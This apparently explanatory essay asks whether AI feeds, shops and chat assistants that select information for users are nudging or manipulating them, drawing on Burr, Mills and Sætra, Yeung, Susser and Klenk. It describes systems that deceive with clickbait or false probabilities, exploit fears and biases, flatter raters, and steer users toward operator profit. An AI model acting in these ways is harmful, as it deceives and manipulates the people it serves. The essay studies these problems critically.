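# How the goals of AI systems shape the information people see, and whether this is nudging

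## How a system comes to choose what people see

Social media feeds, online shops, search engines and chat assistants can draw on far more material than anyone could look at. They choose the small part that a person sees, its order and often its wording. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, cite a 2015 count in which Facebook's News Feed picked around 300 posts a day for each user from around 1,500 candidates. Software makes these choices in pursuit of a goal, which may not be the user's. Many writers call the resulting influence nudging, a word that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized in 2008 for mild ways of guiding people that leave them free to choose otherwise. Whether the word fits depends on how the software chooses, whose goal it serves and what counts as a nudge.

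### Ranking a feed

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for each user. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes these systems as central to Facebook and YouTube. Most of them work in roughly the same way. The software gathers candidate items and estimates how likely the user is to click, like, reply to or share each one. It combines these estimates into a score for each item, sorts the items by score and shows the top of the list. It then records what the user does and uses that record to improve later estimates.

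X (formerly Twitter) published its ranking code on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In xAI's *X algorithm*, the description that goes with the code, candidate posts come from the accounts a user follows and from a search across the rest of the platform. One model then predicts the probability of each kind of engagement (measured activity such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent), and each post's score is a weighted combination of those probabilities.

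The weights strongly affect which posts people see. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an analysis from CSMaP at New York University, reports that in the formula Twitter released in 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the original poster answered 75 times as much. Suppose, for illustration, that one post has a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply. Its score is 0.5 × 0.20 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37. Another post has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 4 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 27 × 0.04, or about 1.1. The second post scores about three times as high, even though people are less likely to like it. People also reply to posts that annoy them, so annoying posts can score well. The formula did sharply lower a post's score if users were likely to give negative feedback, such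 as tapping "not interested in this tweet". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* praises this because it lets users teach the feed what to leave out. Platforms change their weights often, so any published set goes out of date quickly.

The quantity that makers build or train a system to increase is its objective. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, write down the general case with an equation from decision theory:

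EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

*a* is an action the system can take, such as showing a certain video, and *s* is the current state, including whatever the system has on record about the user. *s′* is a possible result, such as a click. *P* is the system's estimate of the probability of that result, and *U* is the value the objective assigns to it. The sum runs over all possible results. The system calculates the expected utility, EU, of each available action and takes the action with the highest EU. If *U* is one for a click and zero for anything else, EU equals the estimated probability of a click, so the system shows whatever it estimates this user is most likely to click on.

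The user has a different goal, which Burr and colleagues suppose is entertainment or some piece of information. Neither leaves a direct trace in the logs, so the system uses clicks as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure, the item's value to her. Clicks are a decent proxy because people do click on things they like. But people also click on headlines that turn out to lead to nothing worthwhile, and a system with clicks as its objective counts both kinds of click as successes.

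### How a chat assistant arrives at an answer

A chat assistant also selects what people see, although it has no list of posts to sort. Someone who asks for a good pair of running shoes might get three names out of hundreds, in a particular order and with particular descriptions. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its makers first train it on a huge body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage plausibly. They then train it further towards the kind of answer they want. In one common method, people compare or rate sample answers, and the training makes answers like the highly rated ones more probable. Ratings guide this training as clicks guide a feed, and they are also a proxy, because a rater can approve of an answer that is wrong or merely flattering.

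Instructions also shape what a trained language model writes. A company that puts a model on its website usually writes instructions that are added before every conversation and that customers normally don't see. For example, the company might instruct the model to be polite, stick to the company's products and mention the loyalty card. Because training has already made the model likely to follow such instructions, a few lines of plain English can change what thousands of customers read without any change to the model itself.

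### Two ways for another aim to get in

Burr and colleagues note that a designer picks the system's utility function (*U* in the equation) and keeps it fixed, while the system can learn its model of the surroundings (*P*) from experience. An aim other than the user's can enter through either one.

A designer incentive is what the maker or operator gains from a user's behaviour, once that gain enters the objective or the instructions. Advertising is an open example. While a web page loads, Google's software runs an auction that combines what each advertiser will pay for a click with the estimated probability that this user will click. An advertiser who offers two dollars at a 1 percent chance of a click is worth two cents a showing. One who offers fifty cents at a 5 percent chance is worth two and a half cents, and wins the place. In feeds, the link to money is less direct. Another essay from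 the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention that the companies can sell, which makes the feeds "good for advertisers first and users second". With a chat assistant, the incentive can enter through a single instruction. A pharmacy chain might tell its assistant to suggest the own-brand painkiller first, so that a customer who asks what helps with a headache gets a true answer with the products ordered for the chain's profit.

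Nobody has to write down a sub-goal. A sub-goal, or instrumental goal, is a state that a system brings about only because it helps with its objective. Take a news app whose designers asked for clicks and nothing more. The app tries many sorts of headline on many readers, and the headlines that hold back the one important fact collect more clicks. After enough rounds it regularly leaves readers curious and badly informed, because readers in that state click. The designers never asked for badly informed readers, and a search through the code would turn up no line about them. Burr and colleagues use clickbait as their example of a recommender that deceives, raising its own utility without any benefit to the user. (How far a system can go beyond this, and change its users now for the sake of clicks later, is a harder matter.)

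In practice the two routes often overlap, since the advertising business is why many designers made clicks the objective. They still need different remedies. An operator can delete an instruction about own-brand painkillers in a minute, but a learned sub-goal can appear even when a system's designers meant well, and it will tend to come back as long as the objective rewards it.

### What counts as a nudge

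Choice architecture is the arrangement of options and information that a person sees when making a decision. *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) introduces the idea with a fictional director of school catering, Carolyn, who finds that she can raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as 25 percent just by moving them around. She has to put the food somewhere, so no arrangement is neutral, and the same is true of a feed, which has to show some post first.

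Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of the choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or changing economic incentives much. Placing fruit at eye level counts, but banning junk food or taxing candy does not. Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, follows the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch in finding the condition on economic incentives too narrow, since it would let a public beating count as a nudge. He would extend the condition to time, trouble and social sanctions. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Thaler and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote that a child must make some effort to find candy placed in an obscure corner, and they accept such burdens only when they are small.

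None of these conditions concerns motive, so a shop that puts its most profitable cereal at eye level fully meets the definition. Hansen observes that people describe supermarkets as nudging their customers all the time, although supermarkets are not really trying to improve anyone's life.

A companion idea, libertarian paternalism, adds a concern for the chooser's welfare. It holds that institutions may guide people towards better lives as long as people stay free to go their own way. By 2008, Thaler and Sunstein called a policy paternalistic if it tried to influence choices in a way that left the choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". In 2003, Hansen notes, they had wanted to measure "better off" as objectively as possible.

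Sunstein (2017) later examined what this standard requires in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. It is often easy to apply. Luke, who has heart disease, wants to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages, and he is glad to get them. A satnav similarly gives drivers a route to the destination they have chosen. A smoker who wants to quit, and finally does because he cannot bear the pictures on the packet, also approves of the nudge both before and after. Sunstein thinks such cases are common, since 70 percent of the roughly 200 people he asked online agreed that they had some issue of self-control.

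Mary's case is harder. She starts in a cheap health plan by default, and she prefers it. If the default had been the expensive, more comprehensive plan, she would have preferred that instead. Both defaults meet the standard, and Sunstein concedes that it can't be used to decide between them. Someone has to ask directly which plan is better for her, or find out what informed people pick when they choose actively. The standard still rules out outcomes that people dislike once they have them. But it doesn't settle whether the judgement before the nudge counts or the one after. This is a difficulty for feeds, because a feed may over the years have shaped the taste by which its user judges it.

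Thaler and Sunstein add another test. They call ordinary people Humans, and they call the imaginary person in economics textbooks who always chooses well an Econ. A nudge is any factor that significantly alters what Humans do even though Econs would ignore it. The order of the dishes in a cafeteria is therefore a nudge, but a tax on candy is not, because Econs would respond to it too.

Hansen treats this test as the foundation of the concept and redefines a nudge as something that works by making use of people's biases, habits and cognitive limits. This definition excludes plain facts and sound arguments, because an Econ would respond to them too. Sunstein, however, counts information disclosure as nudging. The disagreement affects what counts as a nudge when software selects information. If a search engine shows a reader a book she had never heard of, an Econ in her place would also learn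 something and might buy it. If it moves the book from ninth place to first, an Econ would choose exactly as before, having read the whole page either way.

### The bookshop assistant

Suppose an online bookshop has an assistant that recommends one book to each visitor, and the shop knows what this reader has bought before and what similar readers went on to buy. The assistant can recommend the book she would probably pick anyway. This is tracking, which means showing people what the system predicts they would choose. Or it can recommend the book that pays the shop most, perhaps because a publisher has paid for the placement, and describe it in the words most likely to persuade her. This is steering, which means showing or wording things to move people towards what serves the system's objective.

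Thaler and Sunstein draw a similar distinction. They write that choice architects who nudge are "not merely trying to track" people's anticipated choices, but are deliberately moving people towards better lives. The shop in the second case is moving the reader towards a purchase. Carolyn's colleagues offer her the same range of policies. She could try to copy what the children would pick on their own, favour whichever suppliers pay the largest bribes, or maximise profit.

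Copying a customer's choice is difficult when there is no settled preference to copy. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, point out that this may be the case where the arrangement itself affects what customers take. The bookshop's visitor may likewise have arrived with no title in mind. Competition gives her some protection, because a cafeteria with terrible food loses its customers, but Sunstein and Thaler add that the director still has a lot of freedom where tastes are unformed. Sometimes the book she would have picked is also the most profitable one, so the sale looks the same under either policy. Only a comparison with what she would have bought without the recommendation could then tell the policies apart.

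There are three views of what such software does to people. Mills and Sætra hold that it is a choice architect and that its selections can be nudges. A second view is that software has a stronger or different kind of influence when it fits the choice architecture to each user and keeps readjusting it. The legal scholar Karen Yeung called this "hypernudge" (recounted in Mills, 2022, *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*). A third view is that the software mostly tracks what people want, so they get what they would have chosen anyway, with less searching.

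## The view that AI selection of information is nudging

The argument that software nudges people starts from what human choice architects do. Suppose a health ministry wants more people to register as organ donors. An official has to decide which answer the form assumes when people leave the box empty, and may also have to decide whether to use a default at all or something else, such as a line saying that most people register. Mills and Sætra describe the first decision as picking from a set of options that people could end up with, and the second as picking from a set of designs that could move them there. The choice architect picks the combination that seems most likely to achieve the objective.

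Mills and Sætra argue that a choice architect need not be human. They use the computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition of intelligence as selecting actions that one expects to achieve one's objectives. A program that estimates which post a user will click on, and then shows that post, is intelligent in this sense. If choice architecture comes down to selection, and a program can select with an objective, then a program can be a choice architect. Mills and Sætra claim only that software can choose among nudges that people have already designed, and they leave inventing new ones to people, at least for now.

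To be fully autonomous, the software must also put its selection into effect. One public-health system can predict, for example, that goal-setting in a care home is likely to get 5 percent of residents aged 68 to 79 to stop smoking for at least three months. An official still has to act on the prediction, so the system is closer to a tool. Facebook's feed shows the selected post without anyone checking it first, and no number of employees could do that job in the time the app takes to load. The feed also seems to meet Thaler and Sunstein's conditions for a nudge. Users can still read the posts it leaves out by going to a friend's page, and Facebook ranks posts because people have limited attention.

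Not everything that such software adjusts counts as a nudge. Mills and Sætra mention shopping systems that could learn when in the month a customer tends to splurge, then vary prices and send messages that play on the fear of missing out. A well-timed message may be a nudge, but a large price cut isn't, because it changes the customer's economic incentives.

The view is most persuasive when one imagines automating a familiar nudge step by step. A restaurant prints a menu with the dishes it most wants to sell in the best positions. It then adopts digital menus that change at five o'clock, because evening guests respond to different things. Finally, it gives every guest a personal menu in an app, arranged by a learning system to maximise long-term profit, and no one at the restaurant can explain why a certain guest sees a certain menu. Mills and Sætra use an example like this to argue that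 the people behind the menu stay responsible throughout, but it also supports their claim about nudging. The guest still reads a list of dishes arranged in a certain way and can choose any of them, so if the printed menu nudged her, it is hard to identify the step at which the nudging stopped.

Mills and Sætra mostly judge a nudge's success by its potency, meaning the proportion of people who choose the option that the architect is pushing. They set aside whether people end up better off by their own standards. Opt-out registration for organ donors counts as highly potent because around 98 or 99 percent of people stay registered in several European countries. This measure suits software, which can count purchases far more easily than satisfied customers. But it also means that a nudge can count as excellent without doing the person any good.

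### Coercion, deception, trading and nudging

Software that can nudge people may also influence them in other ways. Burr and colleagues classify these by looking at how the user makes decisions. In their model, the user, like the system, tries to take the action with the highest expected utility, such as clicking on an item or leaving the site, but has too little time to work out the expected utility for every item. The system's reward depends on what the user does, so it can increase its reward by influencing any part of the user's decision process.

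Suppose a video site has a documentary that is worth 8 to a viewer on some scale and would earn the site 1, and a quiz show that is worth 5 to her and would earn the site 3. She has other things to do that evening and will leave unless she expects something worth at least 6 to her. If she had time to compare the two, she would watch the documentary.

The site could coerce her by refusing to play the documentary until she has watched the quiz show. Coercion removes actions or attaches conditions to them. Burr and colleagues give promotional videos that users can't skip as a mild case. They find other cases harder to classify, such as a German antitrust dispute over whether Facebook used people's fear of social isolation to make them accept its terms on personal data. The site could also deceive her by putting a thrilling but false description on the quiz show, so that she expects 9 and gets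 5. She still reasons properly, but from false premises.

Burr and colleagues call influence without coercion or deception persuasion, and they divide it into trading and nudging. A trade gives both sides something. Say the site also has a crime drama that is worth 7 to her and would earn the site 2.5. If the site offers her the quiz show honestly, she leaves and it earns nothing. If it offers the crime drama, she stays and it earns more than it would from the documentary, so it recommends the crime drama. To work this out, the system needs a model of what she likes, which it may get from her stated preferences, her past choices or its designers' assumptions. But its objective is still the site's earnings, and it treats her enjoyment only as a means to them. If its objective were to satisfy her preferences, it would have recommended the documentary.

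Nudging relies on the mental shortcuts she uses because she can't compare every option. For example, the site might start the quiz show automatically when her last video ends. This involves no false claim, and she can stop the show with a tap, but many people in her position will keep watching. In Burr and colleagues' taxonomy, a nudge may raise or lower the user's utility. They describe a fitness tracker that helps a wearer who has resolved to sleep better by picking a suitable moment to remind them to get ready for an 11:15 bedtime.

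On this account, much of what feeds and shops do is not nudging, including compulsory advertisements, clickbait and good recommendations. But the boundaries are less firm than the taxonomy suggests, because Burr and colleagues also hold that nudging is unavoidable. If so, even an honest trade comes with a nudge, since the crime drama has to appear somewhere on the screen. One recommendation can probably involve both a trade, in choosing the drama for her, and a nudge, in giving it the largest picture.

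A system that learns only from clicks is particularly poor at distinguishing trades from nudges. Burr and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini, who paired popular stories from the "Top Stories" sections of six news outlets, including the BBC, with less popular ones from the same section on the same day. An algorithm learned to predict better than chance which of two stories people would click on, using only headlines and short descriptions. The researchers then used the preferences it had learned from BBC readers to rank 33 outlets by appeal. The Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun all ranked above the BBC, although these readers had gone to the BBC for their news.

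Burr and colleagues suggest that such readers don't go looking for tabloid-style stories but can't resist them once they see them. Readers might also value the BBC for its accuracy, which they can't judge from a headline. If Burr and colleagues are right, a system that supplied more of these stories would be nudging its readers, although its click records would make it look as if it were trading with them.

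Burr and colleagues treat the user as constant in all four cases, but she may change over months of use. They call these changes second-order effects. Her beliefs can change if she reads political articles of a certain leaning, the system shows her more of them, and she takes what she sees for a fair sample of opinion. In time, she clicks on more extreme articles. Her desires can change too. Someone who only sometimes finds a new message when she refreshes the screen may come to crave refreshing it, much as gamblers crave another spin. The system can cause either change without aiming at it, since it is rewarded for the immediate click.

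The evidence for these effects was thin when Burr and colleagues wrote in 2018. They cite a Facebook study that found that the feed's algorithm only slightly reduced people's exposure to opposing views, and that people's choice of friends reduced it more. They also say that research had not settled whether social media cause addiction. If a feed does change a reader's beliefs or wants, "nudge" describes the effect badly. Moving the fruit to eye level affects what a child takes from the counter that day, but a changed belief or want affects every later choice that depends on it, including choices made away from the feed.

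### Nudges that nobody designed

A person who designs a nudge usually has some human bias in mind, but Ganapini and Panai (2023) explain in *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* that a learning system can nudge people without starting from one. A web designer who ticks a box in advance builds the nudge into the design. A system that learns from rewards, like the news app that came to hold back facts, keeps changing what it shows as users respond, and can come to nudge them towards its goal without anyone having designed the nudge. Ganapini and Panai count recommendations and the order of posts in a feed as examples of AI nudging.

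They add that the goal itself may have no clear source in the original design. This is a much stronger claim, and their examples don't establish it. A feed that keeps teenagers scrolling is usually optimizing for engagement, a goal that somebody chose. The word "predictably" in Thaler and Sunstein's definition also raises a question, because designers often can't foresee what a learning system will do. But the system can estimate well how people will respond even when its designers can't, and that seems to be enough to meet the definition's requirement of predictability.

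The clearest demonstration of an undesigned technique predates today's chat assistants. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had people choose repeatedly between two squares. Before each choice, a program decided whether each square would win. After the choice, a smiling or sad face showed people whether they had won. The program's objective was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square over the session, so it couldn't make the target win more often.

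Practising on live volunteers would have taken far too long, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people from an earlier study, and let the program practise on that network. The program earned a reward each time the network chose the target. When 157 new people then played, they chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected when both squares have the same number of wins. The program had learned to place wins on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's wins when the person was unlikely to choose that one. People therefore tended to see the target's wins and miss the other square's.

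The researchers chose the goal, but no one specified how the program should reach it. This supports Ganapini and Panai's point about undesigned techniques. It also goes further than Mills and Sætra, because the program wasn't choosing from a list of nudges people had already invented.

It is less clear whether this was nudging. Hansen's definition requires a nudge to make use of people's biases or cognitive limits, and the program may not have done so. The same method got a simple learning algorithm, which has no human psychology, to choose the program's target 73 percent of the time. The human players also had a sensible reason to prefer the target, which seems to have given better rewards when they tried it. They drew a fair conclusion from a sample that the program had selected for them. A feed similarly selects the sample of the world from which a reader draws her conclusions.

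Competition between advisers can reward misleading advice, so an adviser who keeps its clients isn't necessarily advising them well. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a betting game. In each of 20 rounds, the player picked one of two advisers and received that adviser's bet on black or white. Both advisers saw the same evidence about which colour would win. One always reported it truthfully. The other reported it truthfully while the player was following it, but when the player ignored it and the evidence was weak, it recommended the colour the evidence went against, with medium confidence.

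The lie pays because of how people seem to revise their trust. Kurvers and colleagues assume that the player gives each adviser a weight *w*, follows the one with the higher weight, and updates after every round:

w₁′ = w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²)

Here *c* is the probability an adviser gave to the colour that won. Suppose the adviser she follows has a weight of 0.8 and truthfully puts the chance of black at 40 percent, while the adviser she ignores has a weight of 0.2 and claims 90 percent. If black wins, the ignored adviser's new weight is 0.2 × 0.9² / (0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.9²), or about 0.56, and she switches to following it. If white wins, she keeps ignoring it. If the two advisers had agreed, their weights wouldn't have changed.

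Across seven studies with 802 people, players came to prefer the dishonest adviser, especially when the evidence was weakest, even though its advice was never more likely to be right. In one study, the preference was not statistically significant. Pairs of players who discussed every decision also came to prefer the dishonest adviser. The experimenters gave the adviser this strategy, so the studies show that it works on people but not whether software would discover it. Training that rewarded an adviser for keeping clients would favour it, however.

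Software that gives advice can state a false probability to exploit outcome bias, the habit of judging advice by how things happened to turn out. In the taxonomy of Burr and colleagues, this is deception rather than nudging because the stated probability is false, even though the software exploits a bias.

### When only the seller gains

Mills and Sætra accept that a vendor can nudge a customer into buying something that she won't especially enjoy but that earns a good profit. Such an arrangement, like the profitable cereal at eye level, can meet every behavioural condition, but it fails the standard of libertarian paternalism because the customer is no better off by her own judgement.

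Judging a nudge by how strongly it changes behaviour and judging it by whether people are glad of their choices can lead to opposite designs. Suppose a shop tries two layouts on a thousand customers each. With the first, 600 people buy the promoted item and 300 of them later regret it. With the second, 400 people buy it and 380 are glad they did. The first layout has the stronger effect on behaviour, but the second is better by the customers' own judgment because it produces more satisfied buyers and fewer regrets. An algorithm designed to maximise sales will select the first layout.

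One reply is to reserve the word "nudge" for arrangements that help people. Thaler has used "sludge" for those that do the opposite, such as a rebate form so tedious that few buyers send it in. This keeps "nudge" as a term of approval, but it makes the label depend on how the choice turns out for each person, which the screen doesn't show. If a shop shows two customers the same expensive headphones first, and one loves them while the other regrets the purchase, the same page was a nudge for one customer and sludge for the other.

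Many writers use "sludge" more narrowly, to mean friction, such as the forms, waiting and extra steps that stand between people and what they want. One example is a subscription that takes one tap to start and a long phone call to cancel. People can object to this without asking about the company's motive, because a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense must be "easy and cheap to avoid", and an arrangement that takes half an hour to escape is not. The profitable book in first place is different, because the customer can skip it in a second. Friction is relative, though, which gives some support to Mills's argument elsewhere that nudge and sludge are symmetrical. A button that makes buying easier also makes it harder, by comparison, to keep one's money.

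Other writers keep the broad definition and ask separately who gains. The economists Luca Congiu and Ivan Moscati sort nudges by whether they serve the person nudged, society or the nudger, and they allow for mixtures. Burr and colleagues similarly allow that a nudge can raise or lower the user's utility. This seems the better approach for software, because one can test whether an arrangement changes what people do and then argue about whether it does them any good. One drawback is that "it's only a nudge" no longer works as a defence. Another is that a shop that uses Thaler and Sunstein's word for its recommendations can easily get credit for good intentions it doesn't have.

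Mills and Sætra see a related danger in the claim that people can always ignore a nudge. They suggest the name "nudgewashing" for coercion that someone justifies by saying that people remain free to choose otherwise, when the design undermines that freedom. They worry mainly about speed. Software can detect that a person has ignored one arrangement and immediately show another, again and again. The nudging as a whole might then be hard to avoid even though each nudge is easy to avoid.

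## The view that it is a different and stronger kind of influence

A feed looks different to each user and keeps influencing them for as long as they use it, whereas a pension form that enrols people by default looks the same to every employee and has no further effect on those who opt out. The feed is an example of what Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, called a hypernudge. Her description is a good starting point for the view that "nudge" is too mild a word for what feeds and assistants do.

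### The speed hump and the satnav

Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Both leave the driver free to choose. She can take the hump at full speed if she puts up with the jolt, and she can ignore the directions. But the hump is the same for everyone, so it slows ambulances too, and it has no further effect once the car has passed. Google Maps works out a route from the car's position and live traffic data, and if the driver misses a turning, it finds a new route from where she is.

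In studies of regulation, a system of control has three parts: a way of gathering information, a target, and a way of changing behaviour to meet the target. The engineer who builds a speed hump sets the target once, but a hypernudge runs all three parts in a loop. Yeung describes data flowing through this loop in three directions. The system uses data about what a person has just done to change what she sees. The data also go to the operator, who can store them and use them for other purposes. Finally, the system adjusts her options based on what everyone else is doing. In an online shop, a customer who ignores a pair of boots on Monday might see different boots on Tuesday, partly because she ignored the first pair and partly because of what other customers bought overnight.

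Yeung also emphasizes scale. A speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, but a single change to Facebook's algorithm can affect millions of people at once.

Yeung still classes hypernudges as nudges. Her central claim is that these complicated systems rely on the same simple mechanism as the fruit at eye level, and that this "soft" power can be extraordinarily strong. She argues for its strength mainly from how the systems are built, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect would be. Google Maps is an awkward example for a critic, because it uses personalisation, readjustment and feedback to take drivers where they chose to go. Those features therefore can't be objectionable in themselves. A feed uses much the same features to pursue a goal its operator chose.

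Yeung considers whether the operator could put this right by telling people. She imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the door explaining that the healthier dishes are in the most prominent places because many customers want help in choosing them. She thinks the sign might stop the arrangement from being manipulative, at least if people can eat elsewhere, though it would probably weaken the effect. She is much less hopeful about online services. She cites an estimate that reading all the privacy policies a person encounters in a year would take 244 hours. Even someone who read them all would have agreed only to the use of their data, which Yeung holds is different from agreeing to be deceived. If Facebook wanted to favour certain candidates in its feed, it would have to tell users about the candidates, because a notice that the feed serves the company's commercial success wouldn't be enough.

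Yeung finds the ordinary case harder, where a feed keeps people scrolling so that they see more advertisements. If the company discloses this and users agree to it, liberal political theory offers few grounds for objection. She therefore turns to scholars of technology who argue that people come to see the world, and themselves, through the tools they use. On that view, a feed arranges people's options and also changes the people choosing among them. This is close to the second-order effects that Burr and colleagues described, and the claim needs the same evidence.

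### Three burdens

Mills argues that personalisation alone doesn't turn a nudge into a hypernudge. One American programme texted high-school students about their applications for federal student aid, reminding them to start, to finish or to prepare their other papers, depending on how far they had got. The messages were personal, but they needed only a short script and a texting system that the schools already had. The remaining differences are how quickly a hypernudge readjusts and how wide a range of data it uses. Mills therefore defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback".

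Under this definition, a hypernudge is an arrangement of nudges rather than a stronger type of nudge. Mills describes three burdens that such a system places on people, but mostly does not say which of Thaler and Sunstein's conditions each one makes harder to meet.

Mills and Sætra saw the burden of avoidance as a danger of software that answers each refusal with another nudge. This burden can make it hard to meet the condition that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. Mills quotes Lanzing, who also writes on hypernudges, as saying that people can't opt out of them "without quitting the service altogether". How hard it is to quit depends on the service. Most drivers can easily switch off Google Maps, but it is harder to leave a site that all one's friends use. Even small refusals add up, since dismissing forty suggestions a day at three seconds each takes about twelve hours a year. Hansen's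 wider version of the definition counts time and trouble as incentives, so this burden may start to conflict with the condition on incentives as well.

No condition in the definition requires people to understand a nudge, so the burden of understanding strains the definition only indirectly. It is hard to avoid an influence that one can't identify. Mills considers a proposal to let users set the weights in their own feeds, using a formula such as

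Score = Ax + By + Cz, where A + B + C = 100%

Here *x* might be the number of likes a post has, *y* how recent it is and *z* how similar it is to posts the user has engaged with before. A user could set *A* to 50 percent and *B* to 25 percent. But she wouldn't know how the platform measures similarity, and the number of likes depends on whom the platform has already shown the post to. If the real formula had a hundred variables and she could adjust five, someone else would have chosen which five. Mills expects many people in this position to accept whatever they are shown.

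Mills may be too pessimistic here. He mentions a journalist's 2014 analysis in which five variables explained 75 percent of the variation in Facebook's ranking, although a year earlier an engineering manager there had spoken of up to 100,000 variables. Mills distrusts the statistics but thinks it likely that a few core measures largely determine what such systems show. If so, a user could understand the main point, that her feed shows what gets reactions, without following the details.

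People bear the burden of a system's experiments while it is still learning. Mills cites reports that Google Maps has sent drivers along slower routes to gather data about poorly mapped roads, and that TikTok sometimes shows people videos they may not like in order to learn more about them. Such trials conflict with the condition that a nudge alters behaviour predictably, since an operator runs a trial because it can't yet predict the response. This conflict is fairly mild, as people who design ordinary nudges run trials too. The trials conflict more sharply with libertarian paternalism, because a driver who takes a slower route to improve someone else's map is no better off by her own judgement, and the trials continue for as long as the system keeps adjusting.

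### Manipulation in an alarming feed

If some of this influence does not meet the definition of a nudge, the obvious name for it is manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the same feed can count as manipulative under one account but not under another. Suppose a feed optimized for clicks learns that a reader who worries about burglary clicks on alarming crime headlines late at night, and it shows her more of them at that hour. The headlines are true, and nobody at the company has ever thought about her.

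Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. The reader can see the headlines, but she can't see that the feed picked them because of how she behaves at midnight, so the influence is hidden. It also exploits a vulnerability. Susser and colleagues include personal fears and anxieties as well as the biases that most people share, and they cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure. (Facebook said that it had never used this to target advertisements.)

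It is doubtful whether the feed's influence is intentional, because the company wanted clicks, not the alarm that resulted. Whether wanting clicks is enough to count as intention is a problem for law as well as philosophy. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* offers one solution, which is to require only that the influence be non-accidental, and by that standard the feed manipulates her.

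Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) drops the requirement that the influence be hidden. On his account, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. He called this careless influence, but later preferred "indifference" because "carelessness" made people think of lazy manipulators rather than scheming ones, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*. The test is whether the manipulator would have used the same method if it had revealed no reasons. The reader may have a good reason to read about burglaries if there have been several in her street. But a feed that counts only clicks would have shown her the headline even if it had revealed no such reason, so it is manipulative on this account too.

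Klenk disagrees with Susser and colleagues about whether people can be manipulated by an influence they know about. Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter favours emotionally charged posts and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still comes away more resentful of the media and the left. Klenk considers this manipulation in plain sight. Susser and colleagues would say that an attempt to manipulate her has failed, because she can take an influence she knows about into account when she decides. They would have to say the same about the worried reader if she learned how her feed worked and went on clicking.

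Klenk thinks this is the wrong test, because whether a car salesman is manipulating a customer should depend on what he does, not on whether she notices. He also worries that if awareness makes manipulation disappear, it will be tempting to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone. His objection is persuasive for the feed, which works the same way before and after a reader learns about it from an article. But Susser and colleagues have a point about the reader, since knowing about the feed's influence may change what she can do. How often people notice such steering, and whether noticing helps them, are empirical questions.

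The accounts also differ where there is no weakness to exploit. The same feed shows another reader calm, useful articles about pruning roses because he clicks on them. Susser and colleagues would probably find nothing manipulative in this. On Klenk's account it is manipulative, because the feed would have shown him anything else he clicked on as often. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling is manipulation for the same reason, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. His position is consistent, but it makes calling a feed manipulative in his sense only a mild criticism until someone also says what harm the feed does.

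Klenk even suggests that machines may be unable to influence people in any other way, because most of them can't grasp causes, let alone what a reason is. This argument now looks weak for chat assistants, which can set out the reasons for and against a purchase in some detail. It is harder to tell whether their training rewarded them for giving good reasons or for giving answers that people rate highly.

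Neither account separates hypernudges from ordinary nudges. Susser and colleagues find the cafeteria with fruit at eye level "plausibly manipulative", but not nutrition labels, which help people to think. Klenk counts well-meaning choice architects as careless when they pick a method because it works rather than because it shows people their reasons. So a feed can be a nudge because it leaves people free to do otherwise, and still be manipulative because of how it influences them.

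### Rhetoric from the centre

Both accounts of manipulation look at one person at a time. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, is more worried about what happens when a whole society makes its decisions through AI systems designed to nudge. He calls the result digital rhetoric. He uses "rhetoric" to mean the art of changing people's views for some practical purpose without caring whether this helps them find the truth. He thinks the recommender systems behind social media and shopping have already automated much of it. This is close to Klenk's indifference, but Koralus adds the danger of control from a single centre, which he thinks could turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism".

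Koralus first argues that personalised nudges make it harder to hold the nudger accountable. When a government puts warning labels on sugary drinks, everyone sees the same label and can argue about it. If an AI system shows the warning to one person and not to her neighbour, they have no shared experience to argue from. In the extreme case, everyone gets different nudges and they share only a general notice that their assistant may be nudging them in the public interest, which Koralus expects to be about as useful as a cookie banner. Fitting nudges more closely to each person is one of the technology's main selling points, but it also makes it harder for the public to find out what the nudger is doing.

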